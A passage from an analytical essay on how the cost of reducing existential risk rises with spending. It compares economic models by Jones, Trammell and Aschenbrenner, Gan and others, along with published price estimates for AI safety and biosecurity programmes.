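| Jones's curve after a set-up cost of one year's GDP | 23.2% | 0.70% |
| Jones's curve after a set-up cost of 1.5 years' GDP | 0% | 1.00% |

The floor accounts for most of the risk that remains. It also lowers spending, but only because it leaves less risk that spending can remove. People who face a 1% risk and can remove half of it should spend exactly as much as people who face a 0.5% risk and can remove all of it.

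The steepness of the curve above the floor matters less. On the power law, each halving of the removable part costs twice as much as the last, yet the best share falls only from 15.8% to 11.8%. People buy fewer than two halvings on either curve, so they don't reach the range where the curves differ greatly.

The best amount to spend can change sharply if spending must pass a threshold before it reduces the risk. Suppose people must first spend a year's GDP on research and institutions that don't reduce the risk by themselves. They should then spend more in total than they would without this set-up cost. But if the set-up costs more than about 1.4 years' GDP, they should spend nothing. Just below that point, the best share to spend is 26%.

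Jones's test of whether to spend anything depends only on what the first dollar achieves. If there is a set-up cost, the first dollar achieves nothing, so the test would rule out spending even when a large programme was worthwhile. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases could be wrong in the opposite direction. It makes sense if the first dollars are the most productive, but 1% of GDP for ten years is a tenth of a year's GDP, and if the set-up cost were higher than that, the money would buy no safety at all.

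### A hazard that grows with technology

Jones treats the danger as a single event. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a danger that continues as technology advances. In their main model, *A* is the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate *g*. A planner chooses the share *x* that people actually consume. The rest goes on safety, which includes the cost of banning risky technologies. The hazard rate is

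*δ* = *δ̄* · *A*^*α* · *x*^*β*

where *δ̄* is a constant. These letters have new meanings here. If technology advances by 1%, the hazard rises by about *α*%. If people cut their consumption by 1%, the hazard falls by about *β*%.

The value of *β* determines whether returns diminish. Suppose society gives up its consumption a fifth at a time. The table shows how much of the original hazard each fifth removes.

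| Consumption given up | *β* = ½ | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Second fifth | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Third fifth | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| Last fifth | 45% | 20% | 4% |

Each fifth removes less than the one before if *β* is above 1, and more if *β* is below 1. Their simulation uses *β* = 2.

The returns diminish gently, however. With *β* = 2, the first halving of the hazard takes 29% of potential output, the second 21% and the third 15%. Each halving takes less output than the last, but each percentage point of reduction takes about 41% more than it did one halving earlier. Each halving also takes more well-being than the one before, because people value what they have left more highly. At the rate assumed in the simulation, the increase is 19% per halving.

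Trammell and Aschenbrenner make *α* positive because they accept, for the sake of argument, that technology has raised the hazard so far and would keep raising it if policy stayed the same. They make *β* greater than *α* because otherwise nobody could reduce the hazard without consuming less and less. Suppose technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, so that *x* halves. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, the better technology doubles the hazard and the extra safety divides it by four, so the hazard halves overall. If *β* were also 1, the two effects would cancel out.

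They defend a *β* above 1 from first principles and with published estimates of what well-targeted spending could achieve, but acknowledge that those estimates do not show that the whole formula is right.

### Why a richer society still buys more safety

The planner compares two effects of cutting consumption by 1%. People lose some well-being now, and the hazard falls by *β*%. Let *v* be the value of civilisation's future, and let *γ* measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Once the planner has started to pay for safety, the two effects balance when

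*δ* = *C*^(1−*γ*) / (*βv*)

where *C* is consumption. If *γ* is 1.5, a society that consumes four times as much accepts only half the hazard, even if it values the future no more than before. Giving up 1% of a large income hurts less than giving up 1% of a small one, while an extinction costs at least as much as it did.

In a poor society, the planner would instead spend nothing on safety, because each unit of consumption matters a great deal when consumption is low, and the future is worth less. The hazard then rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner begins to restrict consumption and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

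Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard rises from about 0.1% a year now to a peak of just under 0.2% around 2050. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today, of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. They chose some of the numbers to make the rise and fall easy to see, so neither the date nor the percentage is a forecast.

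In the long run, the hazard falls each year by

*g* · (*β* − *α*)(*γ* − 1) / (*β* + *γ* − 1)

which is 0.4% in the simulation. At that rate the hazard takes about 173 years to halve. Over those years technology improves 32-fold, but consumption only quadruples, because the share of output that people consume falls to an eighth of what it was. So the rising price of safety doesn't stop the planner from buying more of it, but paying that price takes up most of the growth.

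### What survival depends on

Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and falls by 0.4% of its level each year, the sum is 0.25 and the chance of lasting forever is 78%.

This requires *γ* to be above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain in the end. With the simulation's other values, humanity would eventually have an even chance of surviving each doubling of the date, such as from year 1,000 to year 2,000 or from year 2,000 to year 4,000. If *γ* is below 1, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that the planner never pushes the hazard below a certain level. At *γ* = ½, that level is 0.5% a year.

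Diminishing returns to safety matter less than they appear to. Suppose *β* were ½ and *α* were ¼, so that each further cut in consumption removed more risk than the last. With *γ* at 1.5, the well-being lost with each cut would grow even faster than the risk removed, because people value consumption more when they have less of it. The planner would therefore still add safety gradually instead of all at once, and by the same formula the hazard would fall by 0.25% a year.

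Trammell and Aschenbrenner also change the start of the curve. In their main model, giving up the first 1% of consumption removes 2% of the hazard. In an alternative version it removes about 7%, and the very first sacrifices remove even more per unit of consumption. The planner then starts giving up consumption for safety immediately, even while the hazard is rising, which they think matches the past century better. But the hazard eventually falls at the same rate as before, because that rate depends on how much further sacrifices reduce the hazard when people have already given up most of their potential consumption.

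In another appendix, they replace the formula with a few general conditions and prove similar results. The conditions still require that returns never increase and that the hazard approaches zero as people give up all their consumption. The proofs therefore do not cover a curve with a threshold or a floor.

A floor on risk would matter far more in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model than in Jones's. If people could never reduce the risk they create below 0.01% a year, their chance of surviving forever would be zero, however rich they became. That would rule out the permanent safety that wealth is supposed to bring in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. In Jones's model, a floor only limits how much safety people can buy against one danger.

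They treat technology as arriving at a given rate, whatever the planner does. In an earlier version of the paper, society also divided its research between consumption and safety. In that version, avoiding an eventual catastrophe may be impossible if larger economies create much more risk and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the Kuznets curve but focus on how fast technology should grow. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, stopping technological growth is dangerous too. The growth rate that minimises total risk is then usually above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk.

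### When a higher risk weakens the incentive

In Jones's results, people who face a higher risk should spend more to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner expect them to spend less, because a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient.

Suppose people discount the future only because humanity might not survive. If they believe the risk is 0.1% a year, an income of $1 a year forever is worth $1,000 today. If they come to believe it is 1%, the same income is worth $100, and they will reject many long-term investments they would have made before.

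Growiec and Prettner's model has no function linking spending to risk, so they cannot calculate how much people should pay for a given reduction. They also allow an exception. People who believe a measure will work expect a lower risk, become more patient, and may approve it after all. That exception covers the choices studied by Jones and by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because their planners know what each dollar spent on safety will achieve.

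The two conclusions are consistent under Jones's condition, because the best spending depends on the removable risk multiplied by the value of the life ahead. Halving either one lowers the best share to spend from 15.8% to 8.3%. If this decade's danger doubles and later decades stay as safe as before, people should spend more. If later decades also become so dangerous that the life ahead is worth only half as much, the two changes cancel out and spending should stay the same.

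### Models from 2026

Chong models a person or firm that can make a loss less likely, make it smaller, or both. It is a general model of protection against losses rather than a model of extinction. In the main example, the marginal cost of lowering the probability is

*Ax* + *δy* + *a*

where *x* is the reduction in the probability, *y* is the reduction in the size of the loss, and the other letters are constants. If *δ* is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive, as when preventing cyberattacks and recovering from them compete for the same staff. If *δ* is negative, each makes the other cheaper, for instance because they share a set-up cost.

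Chong assumes that marginal cost always rises, but each halving of the risk can still cost less than the last. Suppose that a risk starts at 10%, that the first percentage point costs about $1 billion to remove, and that the marginal cost then rises by $0.2 billion with every point. The first halving costs $7.5 billion, the second $5.6 billion and the third $3.3 billion. Chong also sets a lowest attainable probability. In Jones's model, marginal cost soars as the risk nears its floor, but in Chong's it does not, and people simply cannot buy any further reduction once they reach the floor.

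Even when marginal cost rises, there can be more than one best plan. If Chong's decision-maker cares about the average of the worst outcomes, the benefit of lowering the probability of a loss depends on its size, and the benefit of reducing its size depends on its probability. Several quite different combinations of probability and size can then be equally good.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a deadline can depend on the curve. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to development. As in Gan's earlier model of an AI laboratory, each fixed increase in safety knowledge halves the hazard.

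In the main scenario, the most advanced AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The regulator allows development to take up to 30 months, so the plan looks possible.

That conclusion assumes that the last halving takes no longer than the first. If each halving took 10% longer than the one before, the task would take about 22 months. If each took 25% longer, it would take more than 31 months and miss the deadline. If each took twice as long, as on the power-law curve, it would take almost 14 years.

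Gan varies how productive safety research is, but keeps the rule that each equal addition to knowledge halves the hazard. Gan bases the numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

In this family of models, diminishing returns enter at an earlier stage, when computing power is turned into knowledge. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In its model, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts later hazards to 36% of what they would have been, but quadrupling the share of computing power that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

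These assumptions also affect when to spend. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner waits until society is rich before buying much safety. Gan models how a laboratory should divide its computing power, and finds that it should do safety research early, relative to when it uses computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, knowledge gained early protects against every later hazard, and the danger ends after a short period of rapid development. Learning also depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount, so the laboratory gains nothing by waiting until it has more computing power.

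## Where on the curve is present spending?

Nobody has measured how much existential risk a given sum removes, but several people have estimated it for particular programmes. Converted to dollars per hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed, their estimates range from about $20 million to more than $1,000 trillion. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how large the risk is, and very little of it is evidence about diminishing returns.

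### What a hundredth of a point might cost

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose a package for the US government that includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They put the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade at about 1.85%, and expect the package to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, so each hundredth of a point would cost at most $40 billion. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, or $8 billion per hundredth.

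Both prices are averages over the whole package and rest on the authors' judgement. The authors imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They count any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, whether or not it is existential, so the price per hundredth of a point of existential risk alone would be higher.

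The average combines items that differ greatly. Of the total of about $320 billion, $300 billion is for pandemics and $10 billion each is for nuclear war and AI. Yet Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI at more than three times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the AI work produced half of the 0.1-point reduction, it would cost $2 billion per hundredth of a point, and everything else would cost $62 billion per hundredth.

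The price of reducing existential risk also depends on how much of the spending is counted toward it. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. On that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. If the protection against ordinary pandemics already justifies the measures, the protection against worse ones adds no cost.

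The $250 billion biosecurity estimate that Thorstad criticised comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The money would bring health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank expects such standards to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume the standards would remove only 1% of the existential risk, because anyone who designed a disease to end humanity would probably make it able to overcome medical defences.

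That 1% is a share of the risk, so the price per percentage point depends on how large the risk is. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median participant gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. At that level, the programme costs $125 billion per hundredth of a point. At Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate, 0.00016% per century, based on the danger of laboratory accidents and misuse, it costs about $1,600 trillion per hundredth. AI Impacts' price for asteroid defence was also high because the risk was small.

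Robert Wiblin estimated in a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that doubling the effort on AI safety would remove about 1% of the risk. The field was spending about $10 million a year, and he put the risk at 1–10% over the next hundred years. If the extra $10 million a year had to continue for thirty years, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed would cost $30–300 million. A later calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum used $100 million a year for thirty years and a 10% risk, which gives $300 million, the top of that range.

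Some figures are prices that a funder would pay, rather than estimates of what the work costs. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a question posted to the same forum, gives about $100 million per hundredth of a point as a comfortable price, or $300 million for urgent work. A 2022 proposal for a new fund gives a wider range, from $100 million to $1 billion. It describes these numbers as off-the-cuff, and gives more reasons to raise them than to lower them.

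The fund would have looked for projects that could reach that price if everything went well. If a project had a one-in-ten chance of going well and otherwise achieved nothing, its expected price would be ten times as high.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, calculate a marginal cost directly. They adapt an earlier model of AI safety research to estimate what one more dollar would achieve after $3 billion of spending. Their 90% range comes to between $20 million and $12.5 billion per hundredth of a percentage point of humanity's long-term potential.

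*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes that spending $1 billion a year for the rest of the century, or about $80 billion in total, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%.

| Estimate | Main danger | Price per hundredth of a point | Average or marginal | Reduction stated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, over thirty years | AI | $30–300 million | Average over the next doubling | Share of the risk |
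| Proposed fund | Any | $100 million–$1 billion | Most the fund would pay | Points |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | AI | $20 million–$12.5 billion | Marginal, after $3 billion | Points of long-term potential |
| Shulman and Thornley | Mostly pandemics | $8–40 billion | Average | Points |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | All | About $80 billion | Average | Share of the risk |
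| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Pandemics | $125 billion–$1,600 trillion | Average | Share of the risk |

The prices differ much less when they are for removing a given share of the risk. Removing 1% of the risk costs $250 billion on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures, whichever of their models of the risk is used, $15–74 billion on Shulman and Thornley's, and about $300 million on Wiblin's. None of these prices is based on a measured effect, and neither is the one behind Jones's optimal budgets.

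### Why these prices do not show the slope

One person could estimate the slope by pricing the same programme at two sizes. Suppose a $40 billion programme would remove 0.05 points, at an average of $8 billion per hundredth of a point, and a $400 billion version would remove 0.1 points, at an average of $40 billion per hundredth. The additional $360 billion would then remove only another 0.05 points, at $72 billion per hundredth, which is higher than either average.

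This comparison works only if both estimates concern the same danger, start from the same level of risk and use the same assumptions. In the table, the price tends to rise with the size of the programme. But the small programmes are mostly for AI and the large ones mostly for pandemics, and different people priced them. If people who study small programmes are more optimistic about how much spending reduces risk, prices would rise with programme size even if returns were constant.

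Starting from Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the coming century, one forum commenter suggested that removing the first percentage point might cost $10 billion, and the next might cost $100 billion or more. That is a rise from $100 million to at least $1 billion per hundredth of a percentage point.

The commenter's best guess is that returns are roughly logarithmic, and these prices fit that pattern. If each point costs ten times as much as the last, the third costs $1 trillion and the fourth $10 trillion, so even an enormous budget would leave most of the risk. But both prices are guesses by someone who already expected diminishing returns, so they aren't independent evidence for them.

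### What one average can prove

Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a conclusion about the slope from a single average. In an appendix, they compare Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion with the world's total consumption over the next ten years, which they value at about $626 trillion. The $400 billion is 0.064% of that consumption. Spending it lowers the risk from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is 5.4% of the risk. The share of the risk removed is about 85 times the share of consumption given up.

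Returns must diminish somewhere between giving up no consumption and giving up all of it. If every further sacrifice removed as much risk as the first, giving up 1.2% of consumption would eliminate the risk, and giving up more would remove nothing. If each sacrifice removed more than the last, giving up even less would be enough to eliminate it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that this holds if the estimate is correct to within three orders of magnitude, but their own numbers give a smaller margin. If the package were a hundred times less effective, it would remove 0.054% of the risk for 0.064% of consumption, and returns could then increase at every level of spending. The conclusion holds as long as the estimate is no more than about 85 times too high. That is still a wide margin, and the reasoning is valid.

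But the conclusion is about the whole curve, and nobody proposes to spend near the far end of it. Suppose that each of the first ten packages removed the same 5.4% of the original risk. Together they would cost $4 trillion, or 0.64% of consumption, and remove more than half of the risk. Returns would be constant over that range but would still have to diminish later. The argument therefore can't show whether the next dollar achieves less than the last one.

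It also does not support the *β* of 2 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. With that *β*, giving up 0.064% of consumption would remove about 0.13% of the hazard, roughly a fortieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect. Matching their estimate requires a *β* of about 87. If *β* stayed at 87, giving up 1% of consumption would remove 58% of the hazard.

### Beyond the cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley make the stronger claim that returns would diminish steeply once governments had funded every measure that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Counting only American lives, at $7 million each, and discounting by 7% a year for ten years, they value a 0.1-point reduction at $646 billion. A measure would therefore pass if it cost up to about $65 billion per hundredth of a point. One that cost $100 billion per hundredth of a point would be too expensive for the United States alone, but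 several countries could share the cost.

They expect little from the measures that fail, for two reasons. First, the most promising measures, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, would pass. Second, as with layered safeguards, each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, safer research or early detection alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of a 1% risk, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25.

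This effect makes returns fall steeply only after the risk has been halved several times. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to remove between 5% and 27% of the risk, well short of halving it. So the claim that returns fall steeply must depend mainly on the first reason.

They discuss an exception to the first reason. A refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save few of the people alive today, so it might fail the test. But they think refuges could lower existential risk significantly, and they suggest that governments pay for them if citizens care enough about the distant future. $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. They expect returns on refuges to diminish steeply too, but if governments have built almost none, the first ones could cost little relative to the risk they remove.

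### The argument from neglect

People who compare ways of doing good often favour problems that receive little money. Wiblin applies this to AI safety, arguing that few people have worked on it, so the easiest and most useful discoveries are still to be made. At the time, spending on making AI more powerful was over 100 times spending on AI safety, and spending on biomedical research was 26,000 times spending on AI safety.

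The effect of neglect on the return per dollar is easiest to see in this form:

risk removed per dollar = (risk removed by doubling the effort) / (cost of doubling the effort)

Doubling the effort in a field costs as much as the field already spends. If a doubling removes the same amount of risk in two fields, and one field spends a tenth as much as the other, a dollar removes ten times as much risk in the smaller field.

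The equation is true by definition, but the condition may not hold. The argument works only if doubling the spending achieves about as much in a small field as in a large one, as logarithmic returns imply. It fails if small fields are small because experienced funders found nothing useful to fund in them, or if a field must reach some minimum size before it achieves much.

Even where the assumption holds, large budgets can remove little of the risk. If each doubling removes 1% of the remaining risk from AI, going from $10 million a year to $10 billion takes ten doublings and removes less than 10% of the risk. Halving the risk would take 69 doublings, which would require more money than exists. Either later doublings must achieve more than Wiblin estimated for the next one, or spending of this kind can do little to reduce the risk.

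Denkenberger and colleagues show how much a comparison between causes can depend on where spending is on the curve. They compare AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, for example after an extreme solar storm. The preparations include backup radios and instructions for farming without machines. Less than $100,000 had gone directly into this work, mostly as volunteers' time. In a version of the model that uses Sandberg's inputs, the next dollar spent on preparation has about a 99% chance of being better value than a dollar for AI safety. For the 30-millionth dollar, the chance is about 50%.

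The gap comes from their assumption that returns are logarithmic. Under that assumption, a dollar spent after the first $100,000 achieves at least 300 times as much as a dollar spent after the first $30 million. But the plan includes a $5 million radio network, and without it the instructions might not reach most people after a catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues think the cheapest steps would still be very valuable, because a few officials and radio owners who had the instructions could use them in their own communities.

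The rule also depends on which money counts as already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues note that work on organic farming and open designs for machinery might have reduced the cost of the preparations by tens of millions of dollars. If that amount counted as already spent, the predicted return on the next dollar would be hundreds of times lower.

The same difficulty arises for existential risk as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing it in 2020. They think this greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents and much of the work that also protects against smaller disasters.

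A cheap measure that nobody has funded is better evidence that spending is still early on the curve than a small total is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the office supporting the treaty against biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a 2017 budget of about $77 million. Nobody knows how much risk a larger office would remove, but even fifty times its budget would be small next to a $250 billion health programme.

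### Returns in a young field

A new field may not have any easy discoveries to make. The first researchers have to work out what the problem is, and they may achieve little until they have trained others and agreed on methods. The commenter who expected logarithmic returns allowed for this, suggesting that AI safety might have had slightly increasing returns within its first $100 million or its first 100 people. The post under discussion was more doubtful about early work, saying that AI safety still had no settled approach and that it was unclear whether past efforts, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm.

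Wiblin's profile gives some support to both views. It reports that recent funding had already produced significant results, which fits the argument from neglect. But it also describes a surplus of money and a shortage of researchers. Another dollar then achieves little if it funds more research, but could make the existing money more productive if it brings in a capable researcher.

AI safety as a whole has probably passed any range of increasing returns it had. Wiblin puts worldwide spending on the field at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, with fewer than 100 people working directly on the problem. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* puts spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020. If spending grew steadily between those dates, the total since 2015 passed $100 million during 2020. A new line of research within the field could still be at its unproductive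 stage.

### How far along is the spending?

Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on Ord's estimate of $10–50 million for 2020. They put US biosecurity spending far higher, at about $3 billion in 2019, and report that funding for preventing pandemics did not rise much after Covid-19. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give almost $13 billion for 2017, for a broader set of health security programmes. These figures are too old to place today's spending on the curve. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of spending since then would have halved the return on the next dollar.

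Between 2015 and 2020, spending on AI safety doubled about four times. At 1% per doubling, that would have removed about 4% of the risk. Yet estimates of the risk did not fall. Wiblin's profile gave a range of 1–10%, while *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gives about 10%. It is more likely that AI became more dangerous for other reasons, or that people changed their minds about a danger that was always there, than that the spending achieved nothing or made matters worse.

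AI systems that make safety research cheaper would also change the return on further spending. Suppose a field has spent $100 million when new research becomes ten times cheaper. The next dollar then achieves ten times as much as before. If returns are logarithmic, this advantage fades as the field spends more. After another $1 billion, the field has done work that would have cost $10.1 billion at the old price. That $1 billion has bought almost twice as much progress as it would have at the old price, but the next dollar achieves only about 9% more. If each halving of the risk instead takes a fixed amount of research, the advantage lasts, because every later halving costs 90% less.
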